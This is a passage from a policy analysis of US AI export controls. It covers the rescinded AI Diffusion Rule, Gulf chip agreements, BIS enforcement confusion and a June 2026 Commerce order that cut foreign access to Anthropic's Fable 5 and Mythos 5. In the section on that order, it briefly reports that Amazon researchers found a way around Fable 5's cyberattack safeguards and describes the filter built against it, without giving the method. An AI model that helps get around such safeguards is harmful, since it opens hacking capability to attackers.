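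Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the purpose of the export program but criticize its design. The government had told companies little about which countries it wanted to reach, how it would judge proposals or what foreign buyers needed. They feared that the program would support sales that companies would have made anyway. But a project that needs government help may have no sound business case, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are often the most eager to buy from both China and the United States.

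They would reverse the order of events in the most important deals. A foreign government would first describe what it wanted, American officials would turn this into a specification, and companies would compete to meet it. The foreign government would then choose. This would give a country in the middle group some influence over the terms, which it lacks when it can only pick from packages that American companies have already put together.

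### Bargaining or a published standard

The case for bargaining rests largely on the UAE. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, no reform or investment would have given the country a clear right to move to a higher tier. By negotiating, it moved in 14 months from a country group associated with missile proliferation to one for close partners, and its main AI company, which had been waiting for licenses, no longer needed them. Washington also got commitments that a general rule could not easily have demanded, such as Emirati money for American data centers. It could also tailor the terms to each country, for example by reserving most of Qatar's chips for American operators.

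Bargaining is slow, though. The Carnegie analysts who defended country tiers in May 2025 had doubted that Washington had enough officials for dozens of separate negotiations, and the Gulf record gives them some support. Three wealthy Gulf governments with direct access to the President waited between six and 18 months for permission to buy large numbers of chips. A smaller country without that access would probably have waited longer.

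Critics also object that a later administration can cancel negotiated terms. BIS moved the UAE into A:5 without advance notice or public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, and the change took effect the same day. BIS could legally remove the UAE just as quickly, and G42's approval will lapse unless BIS acts before April.

A published rule would not necessarily last longer than a negotiated agreement, since a new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within four months. A country is better protected when the terms are harder to change. A statute backed the computer tiers of the 1990s, but not the published caps of 2025 or the Gulf agreements.

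The Gulf states have a different kind of protection, since they can slow their investments in the United States if Washington breaks its promises. This protection weakens as they spend the money, because an Emirati fund that has already paid for a data center in Texas can no longer threaten to withhold that payment.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) proposes that countries dependent on foreign AI negotiate guarantees of access as part of a broader strategy. The paper was written after the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 and is mainly about models, but its argument also applies to chips. A useful guarantee would specify when access can end and how much warning the buyer will get. The UAE rule gives G42 an end date but no assurance of renewal, and the listed American companies have neither an end date nor a promised notice period.

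The other objection, that poorer countries are too poor to bargain, is true of some countries but not of the whole middle group. After BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it went back to enforcing the narrower license requirement of 2023, so Polish and Swiss buyers could order chips without offering anything in return. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its newest chips in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Israel is in A:6, one of the groups for friendlier countries, so it did not need an agreement like Qatar's to get a comparable number.

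The disadvantage falls on countries that need licenses and have little to offer in exchange for better terms. Cambodia, which is in D:1, can improve its export controls, but it cannot match Emirati investment or help the United States against Iran. If the AI Diffusion Rule had still been in force when Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, the country would have moved from presumed refusal into the middle group. The cap of 50,000 H100s would have been far more than it is likely to need soon, and its companies could have bought small quantities without a license. The same caps would have limited the UAE's Abu Dhabi campus to a fraction of its planned size.

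Public money could reduce this inequality. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised using it for strategically important exports that private companies would not deliver on their own, and for affordable projects suited to the importing country. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest loan guarantees and insurance against political risk. The export program offers "priority referrals" to the agencies that provide such help. A referral gets an application considered sooner but does not commit the agency to fund it.

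## Eighteen months without a replacement rule

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before companies had to start complying. It told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a regulation that would formally rescind it and a replacement "in the future", without giving a date for either. The formal rescission came 18 months later, in November 2026, and until then the tiers and caps stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

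Most buyers in the middle group gained from this at first. A Polish university or a Malaysian cloud company could order as many chips as it could afford. But a data center takes years to plan and pay for, and its owner has to add and replace chips long after the first order. These buyers could not tell how long their access would last or what would follow it.

### What companies could not know

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a May 2025 client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, listed several forms the replacement could take: stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, an end to the exception for small orders, new controls on smuggling centers such as Southeast Asia, and separate negotiations with individual governments. The firm advised companies not to assume a general loosening of controls.

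This was a good forecast. Over the next 18 months the administration negotiated with the Gulf states, drafted a worldwide license and finally put new controls on five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. But the list was little help to a company choosing where to build, because a worldwide license would have affected both a data center in Malaysia and its competitor in Germany, while a regional control would have hurt only the Malaysian one.

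Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had also not said whether it would abandon the control on model weights or bring it back in another form.

It was even unclear whether BIS could suspend the rule by press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO about this in November 2025, and GAO answered the following May in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" and that the decision not to enforce it was a new rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress first.

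Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had excused everyone rather than set priorities among violations. It also cited Commerce's statement that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which was hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody's obligations had changed.

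GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule, but its decision gave exporters reason to worry about later enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case. A seller that shipped 5,000 H100s to an Indian company without a license in June 2025 could in theory face penalties until June 2030, under a different president. Its reliance on a public statement by BIS would be a good defense. Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, so cautious exporters paid lawyers to study the unenforced requirements.

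### The older license for Chinese-owned buyers

The most serious confusion was over the November 2023 license requirement for selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement, but left the part covering less powerful chips where it was. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters had to work out whether it had also suspended the older one.

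The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that BIS might now be enforcing the 2023 requirement only for the less powerful chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would then have needed a license for a weaker chip but not for Nvidia Blackwell chips such as the B200 and GB300.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to settle the matter. On May 31, 2026, it announced that the requirement still applied to the most powerful chips because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Operators of data centers that already had such chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". Exporters then asked whether the guidance also covered servers containing the chips, and BIS said it did in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which it updated on June 17.

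Freifeld and Potkin, reporting for Reuters, linked the timing to an anonymous paper that had circulated in Washington that week. The paper warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened."

### Whether there had been a gap

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, "very likely at scale". Some administration officials feared the same, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the best American chips reach Chinese companies.

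BIS replied that it had only clarified requirements in place since 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already sent it a letter saying that it needed a license. Trade lawyers also saw a clarification rather than a new restriction, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

BIS has the better argument on the text of the regulations. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which would have been pointless if those companies needed no license. Morrison Foerster had also told clients in 2025 that the older controls remained and that they should check where a buyer's parent company was based.

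BIS's account of its own announcement is less convincing. In 2026 it described the non-enforcement policy as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements". In the 2025 press release, BIS had complained about new requirements, but it told officials not to enforce the rule and made no exception for the older part. An exporter who read the press release alongside the regulations could have concluded in good faith that it needed no license. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a law firm's note on the guidance, refers to "industry-wide confusion". The requirement existed throughout, but some sellers may not have applied it for a year.

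The chips may still have reached Chinese buyers despite the letter to Nvidia. This kind of letter, known as an is-informed letter, binds only the company that receives it, so Chinese subsidiaries could try to buy complete servers containing Nvidia chips from other manufacturers.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies bought this way. One unnamed industry source told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, but did not explain how they reached that estimate. Even 200,000 would be four times the AI Diffusion Rule's national allocation of 50,000 H100s, and Blackwell chips are faster than H100s.

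The confusion also affected the countries where the subsidiaries operated. In July 2025, according to Asia Times, news media reported that Washington was planning to tighten controls on Malaysia and Thailand to keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese companies. Neither country faced a new license requirement until November 2026. For 16 months, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners had to consider a restriction that American officials had neither imposed nor ruled out.

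### The draft worldwide license

The promised replacement came closest to publication in early 2026. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, quotes the government's regulatory agenda, which described a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology securely. On February 26, BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations.

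A week later, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a document setting out the plan. Instead of sorting countries into tiers, officials were considering conditions that depended on the size of the installation:

| Number of chips | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a cluster |
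| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

Bloomberg's account, as the research firm TrendForce summarized it, differed slightly. The limits were in GB300s, and the highest applied to chips that one company owned in one country. The host government would have had to make security commitments and "matching" investments in the United States, whose size the draft did not specify. On the conversion that CSIS used for the 2025 caps, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s and 200,000 equal about 760,000. The lowest band was therefore more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit, but a buyer just above it might have needed its government's help.

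The larger change was for close allies. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all AI chip exports, regardless of destination. Germany and Japan would have lost their exemption under the AI Diffusion Rule, and the top tier that Poland had spent months trying to join would have disappeared. The draft would have ended the unequal treatment of EU members by requiring licenses for exports to all of them.

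Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought such a rule could help stop diversion to China. He also called the requirements too broad and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. Commerce's public reply did little to address those concerns. It confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of the Saudi and Emirati agreements, in which both countries had promised to invest in the United States.

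Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, 15 days after sending it for review. An official told Freifeld that it "was always a draft and remains a draft." A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the White House review office gave no explanation. The blogger who had followed the draft expected BIS to send back a revised version "sooner rather than later", but BIS did not publish a rule for another eight months.

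A foreign buyer learned from this that a worldwide license was a serious possibility and that at least some officials opposed it, but still could not tell whether officials had dropped the idea.

### Clearer terms for China

By then BIS had already published new terms for China. In January 2026 it introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, after President Trump said in a December 2025 social media post that Nvidia could sell the H200 there.

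China was still much more restricted than the middle group. Every sale there needed a license, while sales to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia needed none. But exporters to China could at least look up what information BIS wanted. Few chips seem to have reached China at first. In January, Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing the H200, and in March Reuters reported that the American security requirements were delaying shipments.

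The policy came with a tariff that could also affect other countries. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the United States began charging 25% on imports of the H200 and some similar chips unless they were for certain American uses, such as large data centers. The government planned to use the tariff to collect a share of the sales to China. But because the tariff applies when a chip enters the United States, even if it is then shipped elsewhere, a Brazilian company whose H200s passed through an American warehouse could have to pay it, while one that received the same chips directly from Taiwan would not.

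In the same week, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, and the chairman of its foreign affairs committee was promoting another that would give Congress 30 days' notice of chip licenses for China and six other countries. A company renting out computing power in Singapore had to consider these bills as well as whatever BIS might do.

### Why a company might wait

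Uncertainty can delay a project even when the project is worth building. Suppose a company is considering a data center in a middle-group country. If access to American chips stays open, it will earn $200 million. If a new rule closes access, it will lose $400 million, because it will have paid for a building and power connection that it cannot fill. It puts the chance of closure at 25%. Building now is worth, on average:

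0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 400 = $50 million

Alternatively, the company can wait a year, read the new rule and build only if access is still open. If it isn't, the company loses nothing. Its profit comes a year later, so at a discount rate of 10% it divides the profit by 1.1:

0.75 × 200 ÷ 1.1 ≈ $136 million

Building now would be profitable on average, but waiting is worth $86 million more. Even if the wait lasts 18 months, as it did after May 2025, waiting is still worth about $130 million.

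With these profits and losses, waiting a year is better whenever the chance of closure is above about 4%. The choice also depends on the size of the loss. If the company could sell the building to someone else and lose only $50 million, it would do slightly better to start at once.

The example also assumes that the opportunity will still be there in a year. A competitor might build first and take the customers, but waiting would be a mistake in this case only if the competitor took more than 60% of the profit. Waiting also makes sense only if the company expects the rules to become clearer. If it thinks they will be just as unclear next year, waiting merely postpones a gamble worth $50 million, and it should build now or drop the idea.

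BIS's promise of a replacement may therefore have discouraged investment more than saying nothing would have, because it gave companies a reason to wait. A published date would have helped them plan, but only if BIS kept to it. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies, and about six weeks later it suspended that rule until November 9, 2026. As that date arrived, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, so a supplier that had waited a year to learn whether it could keep a customer had to wait another two months.

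### Why a buyer might hurry

The incentive reverses if new restrictions spare chips that a company already has. Suppose the same data center can keep running under any new rule as long as its owner bought the chips beforehand, and that it will earn $200 million either way:

| What a new restriction would do | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Make the data center unusable | $50 million | $136 million |
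| Spare chips already bought | $200 million | $136 million |

The company should now buy at once, and would pay up to $64 million extra to get the chips in time. A 50% chance of closure gives it more reason to hurry, because waiting is then worth only $91 million. Even if the restriction halved the data center's earnings, for example because the owner could not buy newer chips, building now would be worth $175 million at the original 25% risk.

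In 2023, BIS refused to give companies six months' warning because it expected Chinese buyers to stockpile. Its May 2026 guidance rewarded early buyers to some extent by letting Chinese-owned data centers keep using chips that they now needed a license to buy. The permission lasted only "until further notice," so it was a weak guarantee.

Companies can respond in both ways at once. Chips are fairly easy to resell or move to another country, so buying them early carries less risk than committing to a building and a power contract, which are tied to one place. A cloud company in Malaysia might reasonably have rushed to fill its existing data center in 2025 while putting off a decision on the next one.

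### Evidence of delay and haste

The public evidence does not show which response was stronger, though there is more evidence of haste. Besides the estimate that Freifeld and Potkin reported, FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) describes a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia over the preceding year. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls. It gives no figures for the surge and acknowledges that it came during a boom in data center construction.

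At least three things could have increased those orders. Demand for AI was growing almost everywhere. Some Chinese-owned buyers may have believed they no longer needed a license. Other buyers, Chinese-owned or not, may have wanted to buy before a new rule arrived. Only the last is a response to uncertainty about the future, and a regional total cannot separate it from the other two.

Comparing Chinese-owned and locally owned buyers within Malaysia would help. Both experienced the boom and the threat of new controls on the country, but only the Chinese-owned companies could have gained from the confusion over the 2023 requirement. If their purchases grew much faster after May 2025 and fell after May 2026, the confusion would be the likely cause. Ordinary customs statistics cannot settle this because they do not record who owns the buyer's parent company.

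The March 2026 draft could be used to test whether buyers in allied countries rush their orders when they fear new controls, since it threatened German and Japanese buyers who had little reason to worry before. But it was under review for only 15 days, and large orders take months to deliver, so any effect would be hard to find in monthly shipment data.

Delay is even harder to measure, because a data center that a company decides not to build doesn't appear in trade data. Total imports can also rise while many projects are on hold, if other buyers are rushing to purchase. Investigators would need companies' plans from before and after May 2025, with dates and reasons for each change. The Swiss and Polish complaints about planning show that the AI Diffusion Rule's uncertain future worried public buyers, but neither country reported canceling or postponing a purchase because of it.

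## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models

Before June 2026, American export controls on AI mainly restricted chips. A foreign company that could not buy them could still use the best American models over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted copies of a model's weights but would have left online access open. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted online access to two models from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. The restriction lasted 18 days and treated all foreign countries alike, so Britain and Japan had the same status as China.

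### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that look for and fix flaws in important software.

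Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

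Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that evening in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The later dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

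| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign nationals | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain organizations for Mythos 5 | None | Approved American organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models | None until the next day | Approved American organizations |
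| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | General public, worldwide | Approved American organizations, with talks about others |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, which exempted the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

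To get the restriction lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before release. After June 30, although the license requirement was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

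### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a particular company to get a license if its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

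The regulation was an odd basis for restricting every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign military intelligence services might well want a model this good at finding software flaws, but it knows of no earlier case in which BIS imposed a worldwide license requirement on those grounds.

It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer goes to Canada. BIS had long advised that remote use of computing power and software was not an export, and companies relied on that advice. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not already have it.

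For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export". Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives reasons to doubt that this covers users of a model. BIS explained in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, design or source code.

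The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's ability to the second without anyone copying its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet under the regulations, giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. So although distillation is a good reason to want a control on access, it is a weak argument that BIS already had one.

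Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore did not settle whether the order was legal, and Commerce could use the same legal theory in another letter.

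### Americans and everyone else

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Germany was in the top tier, Poland in the middle and China in the most restricted group. The June letter treated all three alike. It covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and companies incorporated abroad. Poland's long campaign to join the top tier would not have helped it under the letter, which had no top tier of foreign countries.

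From June 26, access to Mythos 5 depended on the user's organization. An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could use the model, but an Indian power company could not. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the first organizations approved were all American. The UAE's chip rule, published two weeks later, also relied on a list, but that list included Emirati buyers.

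AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone, not just foreigners, and used export controls because they were available. This is plausible because an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one, and the eventual remedy was a better filter for all users. However, officials approved only American organizations on June 26, which is evidence against this explanation. Whatever the motive, export law applies to foreigners, so if officials use it again to stop a dangerous release, it will again formally exclude foreign customers.

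Commerce also published no threshold. On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what standards he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade Commerce to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Anthropic's tests made the first of those questions harder to answer. The company reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that the Amazon report said Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the ability to find those flaws was the threshold for restriction, Commerce had left other models that met it unrestricted. Officials may instead have feared that a better version of the technique would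 give the public access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic's tests of the reported technique could not rule that out.

Mayer Brown proposes that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. A developer could then test a model against the standard before release, and a foreign customer could ask for the result. Much would still be uncertain, because nobody knows how a model will perform until it exists, but customers would know more than Anthropic's customers did on June 12.

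### What allies asked for at the G7

The order came three days before leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France. The European Union had particular reason to complain, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that access within days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* identifies ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the intended user.

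French President Emmanuel Macron led the talks on a way around the ban and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). France argued that withholding the models from allies was itself dangerous because governments needed them to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

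Politicians outside government were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate from Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Far-right politicians Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for European control over AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, instead said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers, which collected these reactions, responds that European defenders need the models to find flaws before attackers do.

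Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats who said that G7 leaders had discussed a compromise, a "trusted partners" scheme. One of them said that delegates had raised it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The scheme would have exempted a limited number of countries or companies from the ban. Which of the two it covered matters to countries outside the G7. A list of countries would have created a new top tier, probably including the G7 members. A list of companies could have included a bank in Brazil or a hospital network in India, but each would have had to persuade Washington separately.

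The leaders' joint statement on June 17 promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how advanced models might affect finance and jobs, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme was still under discussion. At lunch with the heads of the AI companies, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models, but also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The public American reply was vague. A White House official mentioned "an open line of communication with our allies", quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

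Canada's Mark Carney and India's Narendra Modi were also at Evian, and both countries stood to lose from limits on access to the models. Legion's Canadian staff could not use a tool that their American employer had paid for. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is to give 50,000 employees in 56 countries access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under a partnership with Anthropic. The June order did not affect most of those models, but a broader one could suddenly disrupt a business like this.

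Nine days after the summit, Lutnick called the American organizations he had approved "trusted partners". By then, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Pressure for a formal scheme eased after the government lifted them, though the European Commission's July plan on cybersecurity and AI still aimed to create structured ways of getting secure access to advanced models. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to work together on AI, but the pact is meant to protect technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Signing such a pact does not necessarily assure a government of access to the next model.

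### OpenAI's limited release and the review framework

On June 26, the day Commerce approved the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not want it to become "the long-term default", according to the analysis firm Stratfor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that day that the partners appeared to be American companies.

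Foreign customers had even less information and recourse in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. Commerce had at least sent Anthropic a letter, which Bloomberg published and Legion could challenge in court. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so its customers had no license to apply for.

Both events followed an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for dangers, especially in cybersecurity. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days. Agencies were to develop tests to identify which models the review covers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

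Anthropic's experience made the review look less voluntary. The company had shown the government Fable 5 before release, and Commerce still imposed export controls three days after launch. A developer that refused to cooperate could expect at least as much trouble. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The phrase fits developers' incentives, but a true licensing law would also give them published criteria and a right to appeal.

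The details might have included the missing threshold. In late July it was still unclear which models would count as "frontier" models, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government may have good reason to keep some of its tests secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, but that does not explain why a foreign customer cannot learn which kinds of model the review covers or how long a delay to expect.

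### Whether countries will get different versions

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which different countries get different versions of the same American models. This would bring country tiers back in another form. Japan, Britain, Australia and some European states would negotiate for better versions, shorter delays and firmer guarantees, while other partners would get weaker versions, closer monitoring and less warning before a withdrawal.

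The precedent is the arms trade, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons for itself and sold allies less capable ones. A fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, but the provider of a hosted model can weaken it, monitor its use or switch it off at any time. A country's tier could therefore change without a shipment or a new contract.

A provider could give users in one country fewer abilities than users in another without training a second model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are already the same model with different safeguards, and when Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy in June so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort users that way, it could comply with another such order without cutting off its American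 customers. Those customers would then have less reason to demand that the government reverse the order.

Events since July support only part of the forecast:

- **Fable 5** came back on July 1 for users worldwide, with the same new filter for everyone. This counts against the idea of national versions.
- **Mythos 5** went to American organizations first, and foreign partners had to wait for talks between Anthropic and the government. This fits the prediction of delays.
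- **Access before release** had become a government program by September. Companies in the "trusted partner" program can use the most advanced models before the public can, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Here the government is sorting companies, and the forecast was about countries.
- **Britain** lost a privilege and regained it. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before launch. The Trump administration later asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed that decision by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

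In all four cases, some users got a model earlier or with fewer safeguards than others, but no country got a weaker public model. AI companies have a strong commercial reason not to sell weaker models abroad, because they earn much of their money there and a customer in Warsaw would have little reason to pay for a model known to be worse than the one sold in Chicago. The British case is the best evidence for the forecast, since even a close ally with unusual expertise found that Washington could withdraw its access. But the institute tests models for safety, so its experience may be a poor guide to what an ordinary British company will get.

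The same article recommends that Washington agree with allies on what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access and how it will protect them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would report incidents and control who uses the models. Such an agreement would help the countries that signed it, but those left out would go from an uncertain position to a formally lower tier, as Poland and Switzerland did under the AI Diffusion Rule.

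### The security case and the Chinese alternative

The government had a serious reason to act quickly. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability. If they had failed badly, a hostile government or a criminal group could have used the model to attack banks and power grids. Officials could also stop the danger at once, because Anthropic still controlled the servers that held the weights. A precautionary shutdown was defensible for the first day or two, while nobody knew how far the Amazon technique went.

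The order became harder to defend during the roughly two weeks that Anthropic and the government spent reviewing the evidence, because allied and American defenders were without a tool for fixing their own systems. Commerce could have limited the order to China, Russia and the other countries named in the regulation it cited. That would have formally exempted allies, but attackers can hide their locations, and Anthropic might still have had to switch the models off for everyone while it worked out how to check users' locations.

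Critics in the United States objected mainly that the order helped Chinese competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the fullest case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They point out that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a new model as free of "the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to Washington.

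The order gave Z.ai a timely sales argument, and the advertising was probably a response to it, but GLM-5.2 would have come out anyway because training a model takes far longer than a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the usage among its top models in 2026. That rise took well over a year, so an order that lasted 18 days cannot explain it, and price explains more of it. GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one important test at about a fifth of the cost, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

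Most European companies could switch to another American model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available and AI Frontiers judged it comparable to Fable 5. Cyber defenders, however, had no comparable substitute for Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The order therefore did the most immediate harm to allied security teams.

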